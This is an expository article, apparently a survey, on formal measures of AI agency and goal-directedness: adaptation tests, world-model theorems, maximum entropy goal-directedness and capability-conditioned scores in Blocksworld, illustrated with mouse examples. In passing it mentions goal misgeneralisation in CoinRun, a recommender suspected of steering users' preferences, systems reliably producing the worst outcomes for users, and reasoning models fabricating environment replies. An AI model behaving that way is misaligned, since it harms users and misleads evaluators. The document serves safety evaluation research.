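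Experiments show that what a model has written or represented affects what it does next. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a test with 396 mismatched pairs, each combining the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another. On average, the models gave the action that matched the reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the action that matched the prompt 0.13 to 0.17. The reasoning's influence weakened as a model came to prefer its eventual action more strongly. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that strengthening a model's internal representation of a belief it had not settled on shifted its decision more often than chance would predict.

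These results are evidence that models act on their reasoning and beliefs, but they do not establish adaptation in Kenton and colleagues' more specific sense. A model might copy the conclusion of any reasoning it is given, regardless of what the action achieves. To test for adaptation directly, one could tell the model that its actions now have different effects and check that its choices change, then tell it that its actions have no effect and check that its choices stop responding. Members of the Causal Incentives Working Group have since proposed a related behavioural test of intent for language models.

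### What an adaptive agent has to know

To adapt without retraining, a system needs some knowledge of how its environment works. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent chooses well under a large enough range of changes to its environment, an observer can reconstruct a causal model of that environment from the agent's policy alone.

The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a mouse must guess which side hidden cheese is on. The cheese is normally on the right with probability q, which the observer doesn't know. A keeper announces that he will put the cheese on the left with probability m and otherwise leave it where it is. The cheese is then on the right with probability (1 − m)q, and an optimal mouse switches from right to left when this falls below one half. If the mouse switches at m = 4/9,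 the observer can solve (5/9)q = 1/2 to get q = 0.9. Richens and Everitt show that, except in finely balanced cases, enough questions of this kind reveal the causes and probabilities of everything that affects the agent's utility, including variables the agent never observes.

A causal model can be recovered even from an imperfect agent. The agent's *regret* is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy. When regret is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to it, and the model may lack some weak causal links. Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can work out good policies for the changed environments.

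The theorem requires the agent to handle changes to every variable in the environment, whereas a mouse can satisfy Kenton and colleagues' definition by adapting to a change in just one. It also covers only tasks, such as diagnosis, in which the agent's decision doesn't change other variables that affect its utility. That excludes the mouse on ice, whose choice affects where it ends up, though Richens and Everitt expect the proof can be extended.

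Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover tasks in which actions do change the environment. They consider agents that can pursue many goals in one environment instead of one goal in many. "World model" is a loose term that, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, people also use for video generators and learned simulators. Here it means an estimate of the probability that each action leads from one state to another. If the true probability is P, and the agent can achieve any goal of up to n stages at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

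√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the ice, P is 0.75. An observer can recover this value to within 0.06 if the mouse is optimal for goals of up to 101 stages, and still to within 0.09 if the mouse succeeds only half as often as an optimal one.

The observer again looks for the point where the mouse switches its choice. The mouse will try to step right 100 times, returning to the middle after each try, and its first move is a bet on whether it will succeed more than r times or at most r times. An optimal mouse changes its bet when r reaches 75, which shows that a step right succeeds with probability 0.75. This method infers the environment from a policy and known goals. Inverse reinforcement learning also starts from a policy, but it takes the environment as known and infers the goal.

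Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee, but the average error was low and fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. They also prove that an agent whose goals all concern the result of its next action need not contain a world model, because it only has to know which action is most likely to work.

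The proof assumes a deterministic agent that sees the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For an agent that randomises, the observer's estimate is less accurate, and the proof needs δ to be below one half.

These theorems partly connect behaviour to internal states, because anything a policy encodes must also be in the system that computes it. But Richens and colleagues stress that they prove a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their result also does not establish which of two simultaneous events causes the other, which an agent may need to know to cope with a changed environment. And the theorems assume that the agent is competent at the goals it is given, so they describe its knowledge without identifying which goals it has.

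### The choice of variables

The adaptation test gives different answers for different sets of variables. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and whether its readings are correct:

| Variables in the model | Decision | What the decision is for |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
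| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the diagram is. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, one component chooses actions and another predicts how much reward each action will bring. A detailed diagram of this system shows two agents, one trying to choose actions with high predicted reward and the other trying to make the predictions accurate. A coarser diagram shows a single agent trying to get reward.

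MacDermott and colleagues object that someone also has to label each variable by hand as a mechanism or an ordinary variable. These labels can determine the result, as with the two readings of a language model's decision rule. But once the experimenter has specified how to measure and change each variable, the labels are no longer a free choice, and people who agree on those operations should get the same result.

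Abel and colleagues go further and argue that agency always depends on a *reference frame*, a set of prior commitments about where the system ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes count as adaptation. For example, an observer could draw the boundary of an AI agent around its whole neural network or only the last few layers. Abel and colleagues cite the dependence on variables in Kenton and colleagues' account as evidence that agency depends on what counts as the source of action.

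Abel and colleagues present their claim that agency depends on a reference frame as a philosophical argument, and leave a formal definition of reference frames and a proof to later work. If they are right, "is this system an agent?" is an incomplete question, but some answers are still better than others, just as people can measure speed even though it is relative to a frame. In a model that includes only the rock and the pipe, the rock is not an agent, and adding a plumber gives a correct answer to a different question. An auditor who reports whether an AI system is an agent should therefore state which variables the test included, and whether they covered the system's training. Their claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary is harder to accept, because someone deciding whether to deploy a frozen policy has a good reason to leave its training out.

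MacDermott and colleagues also object that the procedure only returns yes or no. A mouse that adapts perfectly after one trial and a mouse that shifts slightly after a thousand both count as agents. This is a limit of the procedure more than of the idea behind it. *Agency from a causal perspective* suggests measuring how quickly a system adapts, how much performance it loses when its environment changes, and how many kinds of change it can handle. Maximum entropy goal-directedness is also graded, but it measures how well a goal predicts what the system does.

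## Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues presented maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a graded alternative to the adaptation test, at NeurIPS 2024. MEG quantifies Dennett's intentional stance by measuring how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than a uniform random guess does.

### From a goal to a score

A goal predicts little on its own, because systems with the same goal differ in how well they pursue it. If wanting cheese meant always finding it, our mouse's first wrong turn would refute the idea that it wants cheese. MEG therefore allows for every level of success. The calculation has four steps:

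1. Choose a utility function and list every expected utility that some policy could achieve. With +1 for cheese and −1 for none, these are the numbers from −1 to 1.
2. For each number on the list, find the policy with the highest entropy among those that achieve it. This is the prediction for a system that succeeds to that degree and is otherwise as random as possible.
3. Score each prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the system's actual actions, and keep the best score.
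4. Subtract the score of a guess that gives every available action the same probability.

In symbols,

MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( ln π′(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ],

where π is the system's policy and π′ is one of the policies from step 2. The sum runs over the system's decisions, with d the action it takes, s what it observes and n the number of actions open to it. The average E is over what happens when the system follows π.

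Our mouse has an expected utility of 0.6. The most random policy with that expected utility goes towards the cheese 80% of the time on both sides. It is the softmax policy with rationality parameter β = ln 2, since

exp(ln 2) / (exp(ln 2) + exp(−ln 2)) = 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8.

No other policy from step 2 predicts this mouse better. The two scores are

goal: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50
coin flip: ln 0.5 = −0.69,

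so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. The unit is the *nat*, which is about 1.44 bits. For a mouse that always finds the cheese, the best prediction is certain and scores 0, so its MEG is 0.69.

| Behaviour | Expected utility | MEG for cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Right way every time | 1 | 0.69 |
| Right way 80% of the time on both sides | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| Right way always on the left, 60% on the right | 0.6 | 0.19 |
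| Right way 60% of the time on both sides | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Coin flip | 0 | 0 |
| Runs left 80% of the time wherever the cheese is | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong way 80% of the time on both sides | −0.6 | 0.19 |

The coin-flipping mouse, which Orseau and colleagues' comparison tended to classify as an agent, scores zero under MEG. MEG is an average per run, so it also doesn't grow with the number of runs observed. MacDermott and colleagues interpret it as the amount of evidence that behaviour provides for a goal-directed policy over a random one. If our mouse succeeds in eight runs out of ten, those ten choices are about seven times as probable under the best-fitting cheese-seeking policy as under a coin flip, and ln 7 is roughly ten times the mouse's MEG of 0.19.

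The second and third mice in the table behave differently but have the same MEG, because in a Markov decision process a policy's MEG for a known utility function depends only on its expected utility. This follows from the softmax formula, in which the logarithm of an action's probability is β times the difference between the value of the action and the value of the state. Over a whole run these values cancel from one step to the next, leaving β times the total utility minus a constant. MEG is therefore the entropy of the uniform policy minus the entropy of the most random policy with the same expected utility, which for our mouse is 0.69 − 0.50.

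MEG is the smallest departure from random behaviour that could produce the system's results. It rises with expected utility for any system that does better than chance. For a known goal, it measures performance in units of information, so a low score can reflect either a lack of skill or weak motivation.

### Why the ordinary method fails

Inverse reinforcement learning already had a way to predict behaviour from rewards, so it may seem unnecessary to construct a separate policy for every level of success. But Ziebart and colleagues' method finds the reward itself, whereas MEG has to score whatever utility function someone proposes. The obvious shortcut is to put the proposed function straight into the softmax formula with β fixed at 1. Researchers often do this with neural networks, but MacDermott and colleagues point out that it has no formal justification and gives scores that depend on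 the scale of the utilities:

| Mouse | Score with utilities +1 and −1 | Score with utilities +2 and −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right way every time | −0.13 | −0.018 |
| Right way 80% of the time | −0.53 | −0.82 |

Under this method, doubling the utilities makes the perfect mouse seem more set on cheese and the 80% mouse less so, although neither mouse has changed. The formula now predicts 98% success, and the logarithm heavily penalises that prediction whenever the 80% mouse goes the wrong way. Its score is −0.82, which is worse than a coin flip's −0.69, so we would conclude that assuming the mouse wants cheese makes our predictions worse.

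Doubling the utilities leaves MEG at 0.19 for the 80% mouse. The best-fitting β falls from ln 2 to half of ln 2, so the product of β and the utilities, which determines the prediction, stays the same.

### What the theorems guarantee

MacDermott and colleagues prove that replacing a utility function u with au + b doesn't change MEG, for any nonzero a. The same policies that achieve an expected utility of 0.6 under u achieve 0.6a + b under au + b, and no others do, so the most random policy among them is the same. Because a can be negative, u and its opposite, −u, always have the same MEG.

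They also prove that MEG is never negative and never exceeds the sum of ln n over the system's decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision. It can't be negative because the candidate predictions always include the uniform policy, which is the most random policy at its own level of performance. The upper limit holds because the logarithm of a probability is at most 0. A system reaches this limit if it follows a uniquely optimal or uniquely worst policy. The limit grows with the size of the task, from 0.69 for one choice between two options to 6.9 for ten such choices.

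A perfect policy has a lower MEG when there are several equally good ways to succeed, because luck then explains its success better. A mouse choosing among three tunnels, only one of which contains cheese, has a MEG of ln 3, or 1.10, if it always finds the cheese. If two of the tunnels contain cheese, the most random perfect policy chooses each of those two with equal probability, so MEG falls to ln 3 − ln 2, or 0.41.

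The last of these basic results is that a system has zero MEG for any outcome its decisions cannot affect. All policies then have the same expected utility, and the most random of them is the uniform policy, so assuming the system pursues the goal predicts its decisions no better than uniform guessing. For example, if the keeper gives the mouse cheese whatever it does, the mouse has zero MEG for cheese.

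### Unknown goals

An investigator may have no particular utility function in mind. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of someone who suspects a content recommender of trying to influence users' preferences but doesn't know in which direction. For such cases, they define the MEG for a class of utility functions as the highest MEG of any function in the class. The investigator can also name one or more *target variables* and allow every possible utility function of them. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are only three such functions, ignoring shifts and rescaling: preferring cheese, preferring no cheese, and indifference. The mouse's highest MEG across these three is again 0.19.

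For a system that follows instructions, the target has to include the instruction. For example, a robot might fetch whichever item is named on a card, cheese half the time and bread the other half. If the target is only the item it fetches, no utility function predicts its choices better than a coin flip, so its MEG is zero. Adding the card to the target lets a utility function reward a match between card and item, which raises the MEG to its maximum of 0.69.

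### Pseudo-terminal goals

Something an agent wants only as a means can look exactly like something it wants for its own sake. MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem about when this must happen. Suppose a distant outcome T follows an earlier outcome S, and once S is known, the system's decisions provide no further information about T. Then the system's MEG for S is at least as high as its MEG for T.

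To see why, suppose that the mouse wants relief from hunger, and that relief follows 90% of the time when it gets the cheese and 10% of the time when it doesn't. We give relief a utility of 1 and continued hunger a utility of 0. We can then build a utility function for the earlier outcome by averaging: cheese is worth 0.9 and no cheese is worth 0.1. Our mouse has an expected utility of

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

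under either function, and the two agree for every other policy as well. Every prediction we could derive from a desire for relief is therefore also a prediction we could derive from a desire for cheese. The same construction works for any utility function of T. The candidate predictions for S include all those for T, so the best of them must be at least as good.

The mouse has to move to one side of the grid to get the cheese, but its position alone does not satisfy the theorem's condition, because knowing that the mouse went left doesn't tell us whether the cheese was there. Its MEG for position is zero, since it ends up on each side half the time. The mouse's decision does carry information about where the cheese was, because the mouse saw the cheese before moving.

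An evaluator can use the theorem to avoid waiting for distant outcomes. If a system acts now for the sake of next year's results, its MEG for tomorrow's state of the world must be at least as high as its MEG for those results, as long as the evaluator's description of tomorrow includes everything through which the system's present actions affect next year. But the theorem also means that a high MEG doesn't identify a final goal. A mouse with a MEG of 0.19 for cheese may be pursuing the cheese, relief from hunger or some later effect.

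### Computing the measure

MacDermott and colleagues prove that in a Markov decision process each achievable expected utility has exactly one most random policy, and that it is a softmax policy. Instead of searching through all policies, a program therefore needs to find only the best value of β. It repeats three operations:

1. Work out the softmax policy for the current β, starting from the last step and going backwards.
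2. Subtract that policy's expected utility from the system's expected utility.
3. Add a fraction of the difference to β, and stop when β no longer changes.

β rises if the model policy does worse than the system and falls if it does better. For our mouse, if we start at β = 0 and add the whole difference each time, β goes to 0.60, 0.66 and 0.68, then settles at ln 2, or about 0.69. The score has a single peak as β varies, so the program can't get stuck at a lower one. For a perfect mouse, β keeps rising forever, but the score approaches 0.69.

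When the goal is unknown, the program also adjusts the utility function. This function can be a neural network that assigns a number to each state, and the program changes the network's parameters to improve the predictions. The search is no longer guaranteed to find the best function, so its result is only a lower bound on the true MEG.

An investigator who has records of a system's behaviour instead of its full policy can replace the average in the formula with an average over the records. MacDermott and colleagues call this estimate unbiased, but it tends to be too high when the investigator fits β to the same records. For example, a coin-flipping mouse has a MEG of zero. In ten runs, it usually won't go the right way exactly five times, and any other count makes some value of β fit better than chance. The average estimate from ten runs is 0.05, more than twice the true MEG of a mouse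 that succeeds 60% of the time. The error shrinks as the records get longer.

### Experiments in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without entering the cliff squares along the top row. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing it up one extra square. The agent receives +10 in the goal square, −10 in a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. The known-utility version of MEG used this reward, while the unknown-utility version used a small neural network that could assign any pattern of values to the squares.

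In one experiment they extended the goal from one square to as many as four, and scored an optimal policy for each size:

| Goal squares | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The numbers are much larger than the mouse's because they add up many moves. MEG for the true reward falls at first because, as in the tunnels, more goal squares mean that more policies do equally well, so doing well is weaker evidence of a goal. It then rises slightly between three squares and four, which MacDermott and colleagues don't explain. This may be because an extra goal square can also raise the highest achievable reward, so some previously optimal policies no longer are.

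Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) scores for the unknown goal stay between 32 and 36. Even when there are four goal squares, the optimal policy heads for the nearest ones, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its movements better than the true reward does. Similarly, if two tunnels contain cheese and a mouse always takes the same one, its MEG is 0.41 for cheese and 1.10 for cheese in that tunnel.

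In the first row, the estimate of the highest MEG in the class is 34.3, against 37.8 for the true reward, because the search failed to find a function as good as the true one. By definition, the highest MEG in a class cannot be lower than the MEG of any of its members, and a network that can assign any pattern of values to the squares can come very close to the true reward. The estimate is an average over several runs from random starting points, with a reported spread of 2.6.

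In the other experiment, the agent followed the optimal policy but took a random action some fraction of the time:

| Random actions | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best function found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero, as expected. The slight rise at the bottom of the middle column may be a numerical error, or the agent may have done a little worse than chance there, which also raises MEG.

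The gap between the two columns is more surprising. The agent's MEG for the true reward is 2.4, compared with 37.8 for the optimal policy, even though it acts randomly only one time in ten. The cliff is the likely cause, because a softmax policy makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while this agent is as likely to act randomly beside the cliff as anywhere else. Accounting for its falls requires a lower β, which predicts its other moves poorly. The neural network can learn a utility function under which falling is no worse than other mistakes, so β can stay high.

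The function with the highest MEG was therefore a poor guide to the agent's intended goal. MacDermott and colleagues built the agent to earn the CliffWorld reward, with some errors added, but a different utility function described its behaviour far better than that reward did. The unknown-utility version can detect a purposeful pattern in a system's behaviour, but the best-fitting function may not be the system's goal.

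### The choice of variables and options

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables to measure. Any deterministic policy has the highest possible MEG with respect to its own actions, since some utility function rewards exactly those actions. They avoid this trivial result by leaving the system's actions out of the target variables, and they warn against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. Leaving out the actions isn't always enough, because outcomes can reveal them. For example, a mouse that always runs left has a MEG of 0.69 for ending up on the left. A system may also be pursuing something that nobody thought to measure, so a low score means a lack of evidence for goals and doesn't show that the system has none.

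The list of available actions also affects MEG, because it determines the random guess. Suppose the mouse could also have stood still, which it never does and which never gets it any cheese. The most random policy that succeeds 80% of the time now divides the other 20% equally between going the wrong way and standing still. This policy scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.1 = −0.64, and a uniform guess among three actions scores −1.10. The mouse's MEG therefore rises from 0.19 to 0.46, although its behaviour is the same. Two investigators could report very different scores because one listed an action that the other left out.

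MEG's comparison with uniformly random choices is a serious difficulty for language models. A model chooses each *token*, a word or piece of a word, from tens of thousands of possibilities, and choosing uniformly at random produces gibberish. Almost any goal that readable text helps to achieve would therefore have a high MEG, even if the model reached it only occasionally. Comparing the model's output with ordinary text that serves no particular goal would be more informative, but it would be a different measure and would lose some of MEG's guarantees.

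The rock that happened to block a gap in a dyke causes a similar problem. If the investigator gives the rock two options each day, staying or rolling away, then staying is the single best policy for keeping the field dry, and the rock gets the maximum MEG score. If the rock has no options, its MEG is zero. The definition doesn't determine which description is correct. Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test excludes the rock either way.

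### Behaviour in other conditions, and the cost of testing

MEG measures a system's goal-directedness only in the situations the system reaches. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can have very different scores if their first actions lead them to different places. For example, one passage at a junction might lead to a room with ten left-or-right choices, each with cheese on one side, while the other leads to ten similar choices with no cheese. Two mice would take every piece of cheese in the first room, but only one of them goes there. That mouse has a MEG of 11 × ln 2, or 7.6. The other has a MEG of 0.7, and only because avoiding the cheese room looks like an aversion to cheese.

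The same limitation applies to an AI agent whose apparent goal in training differs from the one it pursues afterwards, as happened in the CoinRun game. A utility function that only correlates with the real goal can predict the agent's behaviour as well as the real goal does until conditions change. MacDermott and colleagues suggest also calculating MEG under interventions, which would combine their measure with the adaptation test, but they leave this to later work. They also hope to use a neural network's internal states as the target, so that the measure reflects more than behaviour.

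Computing MEG requires running other policies in the same environment, so recordings of the system alone are not enough, though no causal diagram is needed. The calculation goes through every state, which is easy for the forty squares of CliffWorld but may be impossible for a web browser. The policy of a language model that reasons before it acts is also hard to measure. Arghal and colleagues found that once such a model has finished reasoning, it gives its chosen move a probability close to 1, however uncertain it was earlier. They therefore estimated its policy by repeating each maze several times and counting the moves. MEG would need the same repetition, with enough runs to keep the upward error small.

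### Systems that do the worst possible

A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time has the same MEG as one that seeks it equally often, and a mouse that always avoids it has the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues defend this because they are measuring how unlikely a result is to be accidental, and consistently bad results are unlikely to be accidental. This is useful to a safety evaluator, since a system that reliably produces the worst outcome for its users is as far from random as one that reliably produces the best.

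It still conflicts with the ordinary meaning of pursuing a goal. MacDermott and colleagues offer a simple optional change, which is to give the score a minus sign whenever the system does worse than random. The avoiding mouse then scores −0.19. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a signed measure from the start, in which random performance scores 0 and full use of a system's abilities scores 1. The sign makes no difference to MEG when the goal is unknown and the class allows any function of the target, because the class then contains the negative of every function.

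### The missing cheese, the black hole and the second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard test the definition on several variations of the mouse example. In the first, there is no cheese, so every strategy is equally good and wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. They conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. The theorem on causal influence implies the opposite, that every mouse in this grid has zero MEG for cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest value any behaviour could have there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. But MEG compares the goal's predictions with random guesses, not the system with the best score available in its environment. A MEG of zero means that the predictions are only as good as random guesses.

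Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) does not account for an agent's beliefs, because the utility function applies to what actually happens. A hungry mouse that systematically searches an empty grid is looking for cheese in the ordinary sense, but its MEG score for that goal is zero. If an experimenter swapped the smells, a mouse that followed the smell of cheese perfectly would score as a perfect cheese-avoider. To detect the mouse's goal, an investigator would have to test it where its beliefs are true or include those beliefs in the model.

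In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that whether the theorem covers this case depends on how one draws the diagram, because the mouse's choices might lead to different states that have the same utility. The theorem assumes that there is no causal path from the decisions to the utility, and a diagram could include an arrow there that makes no difference in practice. MEG is zero with or without the arrow, because all policies have the same expected utility and the uniform policy is the most random of them. MEG becomes positive only if the utility function distinguishes between entering the hole from the left and from the right. MacDermott and colleagues already concede this dependence on variables.

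In the third variation, two mice can smell the cheese. They move at the same time, and each one's best move may depend on the other's. Rajcic and Søgaard first draw a diagram in which each mouse's decision affects the other's. The diagram contains a loop, so the product formula for probabilities no longer works. Game theorists remove the loop by letting only the payoffs depend on both decisions, but the computation needed to find a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other can still grow exponentially.

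An investigator can measure the first mouse's MEG without solving the game by treating the second mouse's actual policy as part of the first mouse's environment. Suppose there is cheese on both sides, and two mice that choose the same side fight and get nothing. If the second mouse goes left 90% of the time, the first does better by going right, and if it does so 80% of the time, its MEG is 0.19. The theorems all still hold, but the investigator must know the second mouse's policy, and the score is valid only while that policy stays the same.

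MEG misses goal-directedness in systems that achieve their goals best by being unpredictable, as can happen in games. This is a worse problem for MEG than the difficulty of computing it. For example, suppose a mouse has to choose between two holes while a cat waits at one of them. If the cat would learn any habit, the mouse's best strategy is to choose at random. MEG measures goal-directedness as a departure from randomness, so a uniformly random policy has zero MEG for every goal, and a mouse that is evading the cat as well as possible gets the same score as one that doesn't care. This is true even if the model includes the cat's learning.

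The more recent *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* extends the underlying entropy method to large groups. Each agent responds to the group's overall behaviour rather than to particular individuals, so there is no need to model how agents model each other. The paper infers rewards and doesn't measure goal-directedness, but it defines entropy as a long-run average per step, which would suit a version of MEG for systems that run indefinitely. MEG's current definition sums over all decisions, so its upper limit would be infinite for such a system.

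### Whether an objective measure is possible

Rajcic and Søgaard argue from these cases that anyone who accepts Dennett's account has given up on measuring goals objectively. On that account, several interpretations of a system can be equally valid if each predicts successfully in its own context. If we look for purposeful behaviour, they write, "we will of course find instances of it."

That last claim is too strong for MEG with a stated goal. A coin-flipping mouse, or one that always runs left, will score zero for cheese-seeking. The claim is more accurate for the unknown-utility version with a wide class of utility functions, which can give a high score to many systems that only have fixed habits.

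The rest of the argument depends on what "objective" means. MEG varies with the investigator's choices, as the example of the mouse that could have stood still shows. But once someone has specified the environment, the options and the utility function, everyone who does the calculation gets the same number, and they can find from it that they were wrong about the system. In the same way, the correlation between rainfall and harvests is a fact even though somebody chose to record rainfall and not sunshine.

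Rajcic and Søgaard have a stronger objection about which goal a score refers to. Every goal that fits our mouse's behaviour in one maze equally well gives it the same score of 0.19. An experimenter can separate some of these goals by swapping the cheese for another piece or feeding the mouse beforehand, but there will always be some finer distinction left to test. MEG can objectively establish how well a specified goal predicts behaviour in a specified setting, but not that this is *the* goal.

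Rajcic and Søgaard consider looking inside the system no better. A mouse might learn to search for cheese while being aware only of searching for something yellow, in which case its internal states would not fully specify its goal. They also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained further classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as a sign that networks do not directly encode goals, but allow that the type of classifier could be responsible. The type of classifier is the more likely explanation. They describe the networks as linear, and multiplying the weights of a linear network's layers together gives its learned boundary, which can be compared with the two tasks, so the weights did contain the information in a form the classifiers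 did not extract.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that MEG and similar tools can be useful if researchers state their modelling assumptions prominently and keep to settings where those assumptions are reasonable. They propose observing AI agents in realistic simulations with many participants and looking for features such as persistence, without first deciding what the agents' goals are. They concede that a simulation based on how people use AI agents today may be a poor guide to how people will use them later.

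## Goal-directedness relative to what a language model can do

A low MEG score for a known goal may mean that a system lacks skill or that it isn't trying. Tom Everitt, Cristina Gârbacea and colleagues try to separate these explanations in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and measure it by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved had it fully used its abilities.

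### The formula and the mouse

*Capability-conditioned goal-directedness* (GD) uses three averages. E is the average reward the system earns on a task, E₀ is the average reward from choosing actions uniformly at random, and E* is the highest average reward within the system's abilities. Then

GD = (E − E₀) / (E* − E₀).

The score is 0 for random performance, 1 for full use of the system's abilities, and negative for anything worse than random. Shifting the rewards or multiplying them by a positive number does not affect the score, because the changes cancel out.

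For the mouse, E is 0.6 and E₀ is 0. If the mouse can reach the cheese every time, E* is 1 and the mouse scores 0.6. If it can reach the cheese at most 80% of the time, E* is also 0.6 and the mouse scores 1.

| Best success rate the mouse is capable of | E* | GD |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 1.50 |

The mouse behaves identically in every row, so the score changes only with the estimate of its ability. The estimate in the last row must be too low, because the mouse did better than it. Errors in the estimate affect the score most when a system can barely beat chance. For a mouse that succeeds 52% of the time, lowering the estimated ability from 55% to 53% raises the score from 0.40 to 0.67.

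The definition also needs a sensible meaning for "could". If we say that a mouse with this brain, in this maze, could only have done what it did, then every system scores 1, much as every system maximises some utility function if we can choose the function freely. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by testing what a system does when given only one part of the task.

Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that taking ability into account could help with their awkward cases, such as a stone that "craves" cheese but can't move, or the mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it goes. But in both cases, the best achievable reward equals the reward from acting randomly, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no score, whereas MEG gives zero.

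### Estimating ability from subtasks

To get the cheese, suppose the mouse must first smell which side it is on and then run to that side. A keeper tests these skills separately. The mouse identifies the right side by smell 90% of the time, and when a lamp marks a side, it runs there 95% of the time. A mouse that used both skills fully would reach the cheese whenever both steps went right or both went wrong:

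0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86.

That gives an E* of 0.72, so our mouse scores 0.6/0.72, or 0.83.

Everitt and colleagues apply the same idea to language models in Blocksworld, a simulated table of blocks that a model handles through text commands. In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model isn't given the heights, but it can measure any block any number of times. Each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. One reading of a 9 cm block is typically off by about 0.9 cm, and the average of nine readings by about 0.3 cm.

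The researchers first test height estimation alone, by asking the model for the height of a single block. In one such run, Gemini 1.5 Flash took three readings and averaged them to get 9.26 cm. The block was 9.46 cm tall, so an error of 0.20 cm went into the model's record. They then simulate a model that measures this well while building towers:

1. Pick one of the model's real runs on the tower task, and note the true heights of the blocks and of the tower it built.
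2. For each block, draw an error at random from the model's record on the height test and add it to the true height.
3. Choose the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights, and note the true height of the tower they would make.
4. Choose two blocks at random and note the height of their tower.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times and put the three averages into the formula.

Suppose the blocks are 9.5, 8.2, 7.8 and 5.5 cm tall, and the errors drawn are −0.3, −0.4, +0.3 and 0. The estimates are then 9.2, 7.8, 8.1 and 5.5 cm, so the simulated model stacks the first and third blocks. Its tower is 17.3 cm tall, while the best possible tower is 17.7 cm. Two randomly chosen blocks make a tower of 15.5 cm on average. If 17.3 and 15.5 cm were the averages over the whole simulation, and the model's real towers averaged 16.4 cm, its score would be (16.4 − 15.5)/(17.3 − 15.5), or 0.5.

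### The Blocksworld experiments

The tower task, called Information Gathering, is one of four composite tasks. In another, Cognitive Effort, the model knows the blocks' heights and must divide all the blocks into two towers so that the shorter one is as tall as possible. With blocks of 9.35, 7.91 and 6.39 cm, the best division puts the tallest block by itself. Five blocks allow 15 divisions. The subtasks test how many divisions the model can think of, how accurately it calculates the towers' heights, and whether it picks the best division from a list.

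Plan and Execute requires the model to build the towers as well. Each action has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each update from the environment has a 20% chance of including an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. The Combined task also hides the heights, so the model has to measure, plan and build.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They ran each task and subtask 30 times with three, four and five blocks. They excluded runs that went on too long, usually past about 100 steps. They also left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies.

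Most models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfalls on Information Gathering and the Combined task were too small to be sure they were real. *GDM paper*, a forum post about the results, puts both above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%. It objects that the best models have little room to improve on the test, so the test can't show whether later models are more goal-directed.

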